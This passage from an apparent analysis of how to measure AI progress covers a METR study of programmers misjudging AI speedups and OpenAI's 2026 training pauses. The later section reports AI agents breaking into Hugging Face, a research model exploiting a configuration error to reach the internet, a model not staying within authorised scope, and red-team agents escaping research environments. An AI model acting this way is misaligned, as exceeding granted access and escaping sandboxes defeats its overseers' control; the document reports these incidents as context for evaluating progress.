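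A difference of a third of a point on a seven-point scale is too small to make an old model seem like one from a new generation. It could matter more among the leading models, which voters on Arena can barely tell apart.

### Feeling faster and being faster

People can also misjudge how much an AI system helps them, even at work they know very well. In a trial that METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for years. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20%. But they had taken 19% longer with AI, with an uncertainty range of 2% to 39%.

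The trial is weak evidence of how useful AI is today, because the programmers used tools from early 2025 on code they already knew well. METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, suggests that the effect had changed. Programmers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the true figure could be anywhere from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited programmers took about 4% less. METR thought both estimates probably understated the benefit, because many programmers kept tasks out of the study that they refused to do without AI, and those were likely the tasks where AI helped most.

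If the estimates for the returning programmers are roughly right, the time they needed with AI, relative to working without it, fell by about 31% between the two studies. Someone who had felt 20% faster at the start and was 18% faster at the end would have noticed no progress. Misjudging how much AI helps can hide progress as easily as exaggerate it, so neither the enthusiasm of Anthropic's staff nor the boredom of an experienced user reliably shows whether models are improving.

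### Models held back

Even someone who could judge models perfectly could only try the ones a company releases. METR's assessment of Anthropic, for example, relied on scores from models the public could not use. In 2026 OpenAI also repeatedly slowed its development, citing safety.

In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, and there was early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity risk.

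OpenAI stopped training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that training resumed on 1 October. NDTV dates the incident to 2 September, but The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* says the pause lasted 11 days, so it must have begun around 20 September.

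In the same month, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI did release two other GPT-6.1 models, Sol at the end of September and Terra in October. Anyone who followed only the flagship models would have seen no new release between GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

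That gap was 75 days, or just under 11 weeks. In the two years before, Epoch AI's frontier had gone as long as 15 weeks without a new record, so an outsider had little reason to suspect a wall. The September pause was even shorter. At 14 points a year, losing 11 days of progress would set the frontier back by less than half a point on Epoch AI's index, far too little to detect.

A longer delay would be much harder to interpret. Suppose a company's best public model scores 160, its models have been improving by 15 points a year, and it then releases nothing for eight months.

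| What happened during the eight months | Score of the next release | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The company kept improving its models but didn't release them | About 170 | 15 points a year |
| The company stopped training | About 160 | 15 points a year |
| The company kept training but its models stopped improving | About 160 | Little or no gain |

The public would see no improvement whether a company had held its models back, paused training, or hit a wall. People could tell from the next release whether the company had only held its models back, but they would need at least one more to tell a pause in training from a wall.

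Outsiders could find out sooner if evaluators tested unreleased models and published the scores, as METR did with Anthropic's, or if the company disclosed how much computing power it was using for training. Rivals' results would also help, because a safety pause at OpenAI wouldn't stop Google's models from improving, while a limit on methods both companies use would probably affect both.

OpenAI's account has some outside support, though a company that had run out of ideas would also have an obvious reason to describe its difficulties as caution. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI also set teams of agents to attack its research environments, and the agents found flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet. These findings show that OpenAI had a real security problem, and the release of GPT-6.2 Astra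 in November suggests that it hadn't run out of better models.

Precautions can also slow actual progress. OpenAI resumed frontier training in October without internet access, which could make it harder to train models for work that depends on the live web. If the models' scores on such work now level off, the cause could be the restriction rather than the training method. Comparing those scores with results on tasks that need no internet would help distinguish the two.
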